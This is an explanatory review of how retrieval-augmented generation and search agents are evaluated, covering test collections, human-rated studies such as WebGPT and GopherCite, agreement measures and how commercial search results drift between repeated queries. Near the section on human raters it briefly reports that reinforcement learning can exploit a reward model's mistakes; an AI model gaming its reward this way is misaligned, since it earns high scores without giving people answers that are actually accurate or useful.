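# Reproducible benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation versus human-rated evaluation on commercial search engines

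## How systems that answer from web search work and what it takes to repeat their evaluation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component fetches. Google uses RAG to generate answers in its search engine, in features called AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Anthropic sells it to developers as a web search tool for its Claude models. The answers usually include citations, so readers can check statements against their sources. A model that runs several searches in turn and reads the results before answering is called a search agent, or a deep research agent if it writes long reports.

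Researchers evaluate a system that answers from web search by asking it questions and scoring the answers. At first they mostly used live search, which reaches the current web through a commercial engine or its programming interface (API), and had people score the answers. The index and ranking of these engines are not public, and both change. A result is reproducible if another team can use the published materials to obtain it again within a stated margin. How hard a result is to reproduce depends on how many parts the system has and how many of them the researchers control.

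### From question to cited answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) works through the question "When did US break away from England?" The documents are a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever, the component that ranks documents for a query, selects the 100 highest-scoring passages. The version of ChatGPT used in most of the experiments accepted only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so in the simplest set-up it receives only the top five passages. The prompt contains an instruction, two worked examples, the numbered passages and the question. The model then writes that the United States took a first step towards independence, citing passages 1 and 2, and that the Treaty of Paris came later, citing passage 3.

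Retrieval determines much of the answer before the model starts writing. For the set of questions that includes this one, the top five passages contained only 56.8 percent of the expected answers. The model had to supply the rest from its training or leave them out.

The choice of retriever matters a good deal because different retrievers can rank the same documents differently. BM25, the standard word-matching retriever, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight than common ones. If a query contained "break away" and "England", BM25 would rank a passage with those words above one about the colonies declaring independence from Great Britain. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how close their lists are to the query's. It can match "break away" with "declaring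 independence" even though the phrases share no words.

Commercial systems go through similar stages, but researchers can see less of the process. *Web search tool*, a developer guide in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, gives an example about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model decides to search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". The search service returns the address, title and age of a Wikipedia page, along with its encrypted content. The answer includes a citation with at most 150 characters of the source. A researcher can therefore record which page was returned, but not the full text the model received.

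A system can also generate extra queries from one question, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google says its model may generate queries such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

Not all systems search before they write. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58 percent retrieve first and then write, 18 percent write first and then look for sources that fit, 20 percent use evidence supplied by the user, and 4 percent have the model determine when to search as it writes. A citation in a write-first system may support the answer even though the answer did not come from the cited source. The survey's literature search ended in February 2025, and the share of systems that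 search as they write is probably much higher now.

### What a second team has to hold still

Any of these stages can move the score. A team that wants to obtain the same number again needs the same version of at least six things:

- The questions, in their exact wording, with the same reference answers.
- The documents. A fixed corpus, which is a collection saved at one date and shared, takes care of this. Live search cannot, since pages and indexes change.
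- The retriever and its settings. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark for search agents on a fixed corpus, return five results per search and cut each document to its first 512 tokens. The cut alone matters: for 13.5 percent of the questions, none of the answer-bearing documents had the answer in that opening stretch.
- The language model, down to the dated version. Gao and colleagues name theirs (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), which helps a second team only while the provider keeps that version running.
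- The prompt, and for a search agent also the limits on its searching. Anthropic's tool lets developers cap the number of searches and set a user location. From the version of February 2026 onwards, the model by default writes code to filter the results before they reach it, so a change of tool version can alter what the model reads.
- The rater, meaning any person who scores answers, or the automatic judge. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers in place of a person: given the reference answer "2 July 1776" and a system's reply, it returns "correct" or "incorrect".

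Judges differ in how closely they agree with human-reviewed labels. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, compared three judges with such labels on 3,695 decisions about whether a report covered a given fact. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.893 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0.840.

A paper can also easily name a component without keeping it constant. The reproducibility checklist in *VeriTrace* (2026), a paper on a deep research agent, lists the language models, the judge, the page reader and the numerical thresholds. It lists the search engine as a commercial service that supplies Google results. A second team can subscribe to the same service but cannot use the checklist to recover the results that Google returned during the original experiment.

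Researchers who use live search have started to distinguish several kinds of repetition. *LongSearchEval* (2026) describes three. Another team can recompute the totals from 1,600 stored search records and their verdicts. It can rerun the judge, although provider updates and model randomness may change the output. Or it can revisit the pages that the agents cited, some of which will have changed, moved or disappeared. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, treats exact repetition over live search as infeasible and instead shares the responses, source addresses and scores for 11,200 queries. Anyone can use these to check the arithmetic and apply a different metric to the same answers, but they don't show that the systems would answer the same way next month.

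*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), a comparison of commercial search APIs, comes with code and derived results but without the raw search results or page text, because of the providers' policies and the rights of third parties. Other teams have to run the searches with their own API accounts and may get different evidence. They also have to pay for the searches. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the text that the model reads and writes.

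### Products, components and progress

How much of the list matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and evaluators tend to run three purposes together.

Some evaluations compare finished products as users meet them. The live search engine is part of what they test, so freezing it would change the product. Their results hold for the dates of the test, and a later team that gets a different number has not necessarily refuted them. Other evaluations compare components under equal conditions, such as two language models with the same retriever, and any other difference between the systems spoils the comparison. Still others track progress over years, which requires a test that stays the same while the systems change. The *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* page from NIST, the US measurement standards institute, describes such a test for video search. NIST kept one set of queries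 unchanged from 2022 to 2025 and used new queries alongside it.

*DRBench Pro* shows how much one model's results can differ between search setups. Huang and colleagues scored 16 agents by how much of a body of Wikipedia-derived knowledge their reports covered. Some agents were finished products or models using their provider's own web search, and others were models in a common framework that searches a single saved copy of the English Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max, tested both ways, covered 36.53 percent with its provider's web search and came thirteenth, but covered 47.94 percent in the framework and came fourth.

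The gap does not measure the effect of fixed documents alone, because the search service and the research workflow also differ. The framework also searches the encyclopedia from which the scoring criteria come, which presumably helps its scores. The workflow can matter as much as the model. On 24 of the questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained nearly 12 points when Huang and colleagues moved it to an open-source research program that searched the live web. That program made about 134 successful searches per question instead of 10 and wrote reports five times as long.

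Equal conditions are hard to arrange over live search, even for a team that tries. *RubricAtlas* (2026) runs ten language models in the same program, with the same Google-based search tool and page reader. It still presents its results as a comparison of "configured pipelines" because the models' effort settings do not amount to equal budgets. All ten also rely on another model, gpt-5, to extract the useful parts of each page, and the experiment does not isolate its influence. Chen and colleagues accept that live-search tests may compare whole systems at a given time, but object that such tests cannot separate the retriever's contribution from the language model's.

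### The Cranfield paradigm and TREC

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that produced search engines, faced this problem long before the web. In *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, Clough and Sanderson trace the usual solution to experiments at Cranfield in England between 1958 and 1966. Cyril Cleverdon, who led the experiments, wanted to study methods of indexing "freed as far as possible from the combination of operational variables". Such variables affected the first series of experiments, in which one indexing method went from worst to best after small changes in how the data were laid out on index cards.

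This work produced the method now known as the Cranfield paradigm, which uses a test collection with three parts: a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and stored judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. The second Cranfield series used 1,400 abstracts in aeronautical engineering and 225 queries of one or two sentences, according to the lecture *Test Collections*. Each system ranks the documents for every query. Researchers score these rankings against the stored judgments, average each system's scores over the queries, and rank the systems by their averages. The two oldest scores are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. According to Voorhees (2002) in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, this method gives researchers tighter control of the system's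 parameters than tests with users do, and it costs less.

NIST has applied the paradigm every year since 1992 in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Research groups receive the same documents and queries and submit runs, each of which is the full set of outputs from one system. NIST's *TREC Lingo* describes the assessors who judge the runs as mostly contractors with a strong background in analysis. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports that 73 groups took part in 2025.

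No one can read a million documents for every query, so TREC assessors judge only a pool of documents that rank near the top of some of the submitted runs. The scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant, which could be unfair to a system that finds good documents no other system found. Soboroff and Awad describe how Justin Zobel checked for this by rescoring each run after removing the relevant documents that it alone had contributed. In the 1996 collection, this changed a run's score by 0.5 percent on average and by at most 3.5 percent. By 2005, collections had grown so large relative to the pools that the judgments could favour some types of document over others.

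People also disagree about what is relevant, and one person's judgments may change over time. The Cranfield method still works because it is meant to compare systems. According to NIST slides on the method, differences between assessors matter only if they change the relative scores, and Soboroff and Awad report that comparisons between retrieval methods have proved stable. A Cranfield score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will serve its users, but much better evidence that one system beats another on the collection tested.

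A system that does better on one test collection may not do better on another. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that classical methods which did very well on TREC's newswire articles failed on web pages. Newer kinds of retriever are also harder to score. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), dense retrievers often return documents that nobody judged when the collection was made, and the scoring counts these as misses.

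Generated answers depart from the paradigm more fundamentally because existing judgments don't cover them. A judgment of a document from 1996 still applies when a new system retrieves that document, but a person or program has to judge every newly written answer. Soboroff and Awad say this is why current evaluations of generated text, including those in the TREC tracks (shared tasks) for RAG, do not produce reusable test collections. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 includes a track, AutoJudge, that tests how well LLM judges can do this by comparing their judgments with the assessors'.

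### Scores for answers and measures of agreement

Assessors grade answers more consistently by listing nuggets, the short facts a good answer should contain. For the question about American independence, one nugget could be "declared independence in July 1776" and another "signed a peace treaty in 1783". An answer that gave only the date of the treaty would cover one of the two.

Citations need their own scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that the cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of its citations that contribute support. Suppose an answer makes two statements. The first cites two passages, one that fully supports it and one about something else. The second cites one passage, which does not support it. Citation recall is then one half and citation precision is one third.

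An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, can automatically test whether one text, taken as true, establishes another. Given "Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris on 3 September 1783", it should accept "The treaty dates from 1783" and reject "The treaty ended the war", which is true but does not follow from the passage. A false statement, however, gets full marks if it cites a source with the same error.

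Researchers compare automatic scores with human ones to find out whether the automatic scores can replace them. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same systems agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in a different order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of four systems differ only in the order of the top two, they agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In *DRBench Pro*, experts rated six reports on each of 12 questions, and the benchmark's scores reached average taus between 0.696 and 0.751. Leaving ties aside, the scores put about two of the 15 pairs of reports per question in a different order from the experts' ratings.

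Cohen's kappa applies to single decisions and subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If two raters each accept 90 percent of citations, they would agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A high percentage of agreement can therefore hide a rather weak ability to spot bad citations.

The usual measure of similarity between two lists of search results is Jaccard overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of ten pages with five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

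Researchers still evaluate these systems in different ways, even with a shared set of definitions. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 different evaluation metrics in the 134 papers they examined. When Gao and colleagues introduced the ALCE benchmark in 2023, they complained that existing work relied mainly on commercial search engines and human evaluation, which made it hard to reproduce results or compare methods.

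## Studies in which people rated answers built on commercial search

Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 set the pattern that Gao and colleagues complained about. OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a language model to answer questions using a commercial search engine's results, and paid people to rate the answers. A group at Stanford then paid people to check the citations of four public search products. A larger study from Berkeley in 2025 based its main results on votes from the people who had asked the questions instead of paid raters.

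### Two research systems, on Bing and on Google

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a summary of the browser's current state and issues one command, such as sending a query to Microsoft's Bing API, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 steps it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted. Nearly all the questions, such as why society decided that certain words are "bad", came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

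Nakano and colleagues used human judgment to build WebGPT as well as to test it. Contractors first answered about 6,000 questions using the same browser as the model, which learned to imitate them. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Most of these comparisons were used to train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The best version of WebGPT writes 64 answers to each question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

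On new questions, raters preferred this version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. Ties counted as half in both cases.

The two percentages come from different rating procedures. For the comparison with demonstrators, contractors worked from a video and a long instruction document. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and compared the two answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, only the verdict was required in nine out of ten comparisons. Contractors did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

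For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions. The contractors judged which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful, and could use a search engine to check claims. If the right answer depended on the date, they accepted any answer that had been right in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president.

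Nakano and colleagues consider the smaller figure, 56 percent, more meaningful. Raters can check an answer more easily when it has references, and detailed instructions clarify what they are judging. WebGPT's style also differs from that of Reddit users, so raters could sometimes have guessed which answer was which. And many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort answers, which are easy to beat.

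However, the 56 percent figure has its own weakness, because Nakano and colleagues used the same procedure for this test as for the comparisons that trained the reward model. WebGPT's answers were therefore selected to suit this kind of rater with these instructions, an advantage the demonstrators did not have.

Raters also disagreed fairly often, despite a paid trial period and checks on their work. Pairs of contractors agreed on 73 percent of comparisons, and a contractor and a researcher agreed on 74 percent, counting half an agreement when only one of the two chose a tie. The five most active of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data, so a second team with other contractors could well get a different result. Each comparison took about ten minutes, or roughly 3,600 hours for the whole set.

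*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with a simpler design. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, without writing its own queries, and reads the pages that come back. It then writes many short candidate answers, each with one word-for-word quotation as evidence, and uses a reward model to choose among them.

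Raters judged, yes or no, whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported this claim, but raters did not accept it as a reasonable reply to the question.

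The best versions of GopherCite passed both tests on 80 percent of questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and on 67 percent of ELI5 questions. The human-selected answers and evidence included in Natural Questions scored 83.5 percent.

These percentages are based on only 115 and 121 questions. Menick and colleagues used small subsets partly to limit the cost of rating. Raters could also skip questions, which reduced the Natural Questions set from 307 to the 115 for which every system had a rated answer. The margins of error are about 6 and 7 points at 90 percent confidence, and halving them would take four times as many questions.

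Small differences between systems are hard to interpret. One version of GopherCite scored 80.0 percent with pages from the whole web and 74.8 percent with pages from Wikipedia only. The gap could be a real advantage of the open web or could be due to chance.

Menick and colleagues selected raters by how well they agreed with the researchers. In the first round, 100 people in the UK rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and 24 people reached the required 85 percent agreement. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 "super raters". Three super raters judged each answer on Natural Questions, and the researchers used the majority judgment. For ELI5, the researchers used new raters instead, with six judging each answer.

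This kind of screening makes ratings more consistent, but partly by excluding people who interpret the criteria differently. Another team that screened raters against its own judgments could get equally consistent ratings based on a different standard.

The two studies also show that such percentages are a poor basis for comparing systems. Both compared a system's answers with top-voted Reddit answers to ELI5 questions. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69 percent of the time and GopherCite's 43 percent, but WebGPT was not necessarily the better system. Menick and colleagues kept only Reddit answers that contained a link, and these were better than average. They also left GopherCite's quotations in the text, whereas Nakano and colleagues had removed WebGPT's citations. Menick and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable, because the questions, raters and procedures all differ.

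### An audit of four search products

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four products built by others: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Between late February and late March 2023, they sent 1,450 queries to each product and saved the first answer to each query. The queries included old Google searches, how-to questions, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?"

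For one set of 150 queries, they monitored ELI5 and sent each new question to the engines as soon as someone posted it, before there were any Reddit replies to find. This imitated real use well, but nobody can repeat it with the same questions because the replies are now online.

The raters were 34 people who had passed a qualification test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first read each answer without its citations and rated its fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5. They then picked out the statements that needed a source, opened the cited pages and judged whether the pages supported the statements. Raters earned $1.00 for an answer with citations, which took about four minutes, and $0.38 for one without. At those rates, pay for the main round came to at most about $5,500.

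| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

Liu and colleagues stress that, on average, citations fully supported only about half of the statements, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their statement. The first figure, recall, depends heavily on YouChat, which often gave no citations; the other three engines average 65 percent. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7 percent of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, so the engines were not all scored on the same questions.

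The best-known finding is that citation precision and perceived usefulness were inversely related, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues think this happened because some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources. The source page nearly always supports a copied sentence, but that sentence may have little to do with the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was not very useful.

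The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The four pairs of averages in the table are enough to produce it, so it seems to rest on four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 of a point. Liu and colleagues conclude that the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations, but four averages can show only that the engines with less precise citations got slightly higher ratings, not that the same holds among the answers of any one engine.

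To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had three people rate each of 250 answers. Pairs of raters agreed 86 percent of the time on usefulness, with the five-point scale reduced to three points, and 82 percent of the time on whether a citation supported its statement. If raters accept about three in four citations, they would agree about 62 percent of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa for citation support would be only around 0.5. In the main round, one person rated each answer, so individual judgments are noisy, but averages over more than a thousand answers per engine should be much steadier.

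### What counted as supported

All three studies measured whether sources supported an answer, but they defined support differently. Nakano and colleagues did not require a reference for common knowledge. Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the world, including "The sky is blue". An obvious but uncited sentence would therefore lower citation recall in the second study but not count against the answer in the first. Menick and colleagues had raters reject an answer if the raters needed any extra information to be convinced, or happened to know that it was false.

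Even that last rule did not keep out false answers. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. When raters saw the quotations, they found 59.3 percent of the answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2 percent both true and informative. For example, GopherCite answered a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you with "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

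The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true. They were applying their given definition of "supported" to a case its authors had not foreseen. Another team could use the same instructions and still get different ratings if its raters decided such cases differently.

### Votes from people with their own questions

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had users judge the answers to their own questions, so that paid raters didn't have to guess what the person asking wanted to know. On their website, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models that can search the web, and can vote for one of them. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models and about 70 languages.

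The questions were unlike those in most benchmarks, in that only 19.3 percent asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis, explanations or a summary of several sources, and more than a fifth of the conversations went beyond one exchange.

Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength. If systems A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the model predicts that a user will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). They then added features of the two answers, such as length and number of citations, to see how each related to the votes. A positive coefficient means that users tended to prefer the answer with more of the feature.

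Users tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (0.285) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273). One extra unit of either kind, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50 to about 57 percent. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

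Voters gave about as much credit for irrelevant citations as for good ones. Miroyan and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and it also depends on the language model having labelled the citations correctly. But it's what one would expect if few people open the links. Raters in the audit by Liu and colleagues similarly gave their highest usefulness scores to the engine with the worst citations, but they could not see the citations when they scored usefulness, so the two results probably have different causes.

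Users were slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia (coefficient −0.071), which matters for benchmarks that use it as their fixed corpus. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for questions about current events such as sports news.

Votes also depend on where people cast them. On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, without web search against models that had it. Users preferred the models with search in 126 contests and Gemini without search in 90, with 99 ties. The researchers also compared Gemini with and without search on a general chat site, where users do not expect web search. Users there preferred the version with search in 143 contests and the version without it in 156, with 245 ties, and the difference was not significant.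 The two tests used different opponents, but the questions people ask on each site and the answers they expect probably explain part of the contrast.

To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the contests. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. Miroyan and colleagues expect some disagreement, because only the person who asked knows what they wanted. This is a fair point, but it makes the votes hard to check, because a user who disagrees with an expert may have a private reason or may have been careless.

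### What a second team could rerun

None of the four studies can be repeated from start to finish. What remains possible depends mostly on what the researchers stored and shared.

| Study | Shared materials | Still possible | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | 19,578 comparisons, with questions, quotations, answers and preferences | Having new raters judge the same pairs | Producing new answers with the same model and search service |
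| Menick and colleagues | Answers, quotations and ratings for both main test sets; full instructions | Having new raters judge the same answers under the same instructions | Producing new answers with the same model and search results |
| Liu and colleagues | The raters' annotations; full guidelines | Recomputing the scores; applying the guidelines to current products | Testing the four products as they were in March 2023 |
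| Miroyan and colleagues | Conversations, votes, page addresses and records of each model's steps | Recomputing the analysis; comparing automatic scores with the votes | Getting the same users to vote on new answers |

OpenAI and DeepMind never released the trained models, and Microsoft has since retired the Bing API that WebGPT relied on. NeevaAI was the first product in the audit to disappear, when Neeva closed its search engine in June 2023, about three months after Liu and colleagues tested it. Microsoft later renamed Bing Chat as Copilot. Perplexity is still in business, but its models and the web have both changed, so sending it the same 1,450 queries now would not repeat the original test.

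The rating step is easier to repeat, particularly for GopherCite. Menick and colleagues told raters to use only the information on the screen, which was an answer and a quotation, and they have published both. WebGPT's comparisons also include the quoted passages. New raters could judge 500 of those comparisons in about 83 hours at the original pace, which would show how much the results depend on the raters. In the audit, however, raters opened the cited pages on the live web. To judge those citations again fairly, new raters would need the pages as they stood in early 2023.

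### What happens when researchers repeat human evaluations

Most of the evidence on repeating human evaluations comes from other parts of natural language processing (NLP). In a project called ReproHum, many partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations. In 2023 its organisers, Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues, reported that only 13 percent of the papers they had examined were practical to repeat and had enough information available. When they looked more closely at the experiments they had selected, all but one had flaws that made it doubtful whether repeating them was worthwhile.

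*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a 2026 review, finds that poor documentation makes human evaluations in particular harder to repeat.

 

The same review covers experimental errors and software bugs, and notes that a bug can persist even when a second team obtains the same result. Repeating an evaluation shows that its result is stable, but not necessarily that it is correct.

Vague criteria also cause disagreement between raters. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report on repeating an evaluation of computer-written explanations for fact-checks, describes the combined effect of vague criteria and too little training. Raters then differ both in what they think of a text and in what they think the question means, and the scores mix the two. The long instructions and trial periods for WebGPT and GopherCite were attempts to prevent this.

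Finding skilled raters can also be difficult. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes an attempt to repeat an evaluation of software that detects when a machine translation has added or left out information. The original experiment included translations from English into Chinese and German, but the second team could repeat only the German half because it lacked skilled raters for Chinese.

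Belz and her colleagues have also organised a series of shared tasks in which teams repeat earlier evaluations and compare the results. *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) received five such studies, which showed varying degrees of reproducibility. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) was the fourth round and is part of a research programme to develop the theory and practice of assessing reproducibility. The fifth round was *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025).

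The three founding studies of cited answers did rather well by these standards. They describe their raters and procedures in detail and share ratings that others can examine. The main obstacles to repeating them are the search engine and the model. ReproHum's laboratories usually don't have this problem because they can show new raters the original texts.

### The case for human raters

The main argument for paying people to rate answers, or for asking users to vote on them, is that people can tell whether an answer is useful. Nakano and colleagues chose human comparisons partly because earlier work had found that ROUGE-L was not meaningful for long answers. ROUGE-L is an automatic score based on the words an answer shares with a reference answer, but two good explanations of, for example, why some words are taboo may have few words in common.

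Citation scores do not show whether an answer is useful. Bing Chat's answer about the evolution of society would score well on citation precision, whether a person or a program checked the citations. Its main problem, that it was about the wrong kind of evolution, emerged only from a separate question about usefulness. Asking about usefulness is even more important for the open-ended requests that make up most of Search Arena, because they often have no single correct answer to compare with.

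But people judge other aspects of quality less reliably. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test how often WebGPT fabricated information, because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot. Menick and colleagues found that preferences between GopherCite and human answers often depended on structure rather than content. Search Arena voters favoured longer answers and irrelevant citations. A high preference score is therefore decent evidence that people like a system's answers, but not that the answers are accurate or well sourced.

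Researchers can also automate some of the judgment of usefulness. Nakano and colleagues found human evaluations noisy and expensive, so in some experiments they used a separate reward model, trained on the raters' comparisons, in place of human raters. It predicted human preferences well for answers that WebGPT had chosen from up to 64 candidates. They did not rely on it for models trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward score, because such training can exploit a reward model's mistakes.

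Miroyan and colleagues similarly suggest training models on the Search Arena votes so that researchers can score new systems without waiting for new voters. They would combine these scores with separate measures of factual accuracy and citation support. Without those measures, a model trained on the votes would probably learn to reward irrelevant citations too.

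## Studies that repeat the same query on commercial search

A team that repeats a human evaluation cannot test the search engine as it was the first time. Several groups have measured the effect by sending the same queries to commercial search systems more than once and comparing the pages, the answers or both. The pages change a great deal, and some changes appear within minutes. Average scores often change much less, which helps some evaluations but not those that check citations.

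### How much the results change

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) took 100 queries from an agent's tool calls and sent them to Google again, either almost immediately or about a week later. Their agent gets Google's results through Serper, a company that sells access to them. For each pair of result lists, they counted how many results appeared in both and how many of those kept the same rank.

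| Average per query | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both lists, almost same time | 0.88 | 2.53 | 4.20 | 7.67 |
| Same rank, almost same time | 0.88 | 2.35 | 3.48 | 5.64 |
| In both lists, one week apart | 0.77 | 2.04 | 3.34 | 6.01 |
| Same rank, one week apart | 0.77 | 1.71 | 2.22 | 2.93 |

After a week, about four of the top ten results had changed. But more than two differed even between almost simultaneous requests, when the web cannot have changed much. More than half of the week's turnover therefore seems to come from the search service rather than from new or edited pages. Running tests closer together reduces these differences but does not eliminate them.

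One example is a query about E. Howard Hunt, an American intelligence officer who also wrote spy novels. The first search returned Wikipedia, an Amazon author page, Fantastic Fiction, Goodreads and a Spyscape article, in that order. The second returned Wikipedia, Goodreads, an Amazon author page at a different address, Fantastic Fiction and the same Spyscape article. The lists share four of six distinct addresses, so their Jaccard overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Only Wikipedia and Spyscape kept their rank. If the two Amazon addresses count as one page, the overlap rises to 5/5, or 1. Someone looking for facts about Hunt would probably learn much the same from either list.

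By the same formula, the averages for the top ten correspond to an overlap of roughly 0.62 at almost the same time and 0.43 after a week. For the top three, they correspond to 0.73 and 0.52.

Much of the turnover seems to happen in the first week, with overlap falling more slowly after that. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also used Serper and repeated 2,000 questions from each of the question sets TriviaQA and HotpotQA after about three months. The average overlap in the top three results was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, or 0.30 and 0.24 when rank also counted. The comparison with *DR Tulu* is rough because the queries differ.

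Systems that write answers change their sources faster than ordinary search does. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five such systems in July and August 2025 and again in September. The overlap between the two rounds was 0.45 for links from ordinary search but only 0.18 for links in Google's AI Overviews. One likely reason is that AI Overviews choose from a wider pool. More than 40 percent of their links were outside the top 100 ordinary results.

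*Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages cited on 5 and 6 June for 41 combinations of a prompt and an AI search engine, and measured an average turnover of 67 percent. Turnover among the top five citations was 69 percent, so the changes weren't confined to minor sources at the end of the list.

Deep research agents may be less stable still, since they run many searches and each one can change the direction of their research. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one system the same prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 pages each, but two reports typically shared only one or two (a median overlap of just over 0.01). The overlap between the people, organisations and other entities they named was about 0.12. The study used only one prompt on one system, and a prompt with fewer suitable sources might give more consistent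 reports.

The text of a page can also change while its address stays the same. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) fetched the top pages for about 8,000 questions, then fetched them again at intervals of up to seven days. It estimated that half of the pages change within 3 hours for questions about fast-moving subjects and within 22 days for questions with timeless answers. The 22-day figure is an extrapolation from a week of observations. The study counted any difference in a page's main text as a change, so a corrected typo counted the same as a deleted answer.

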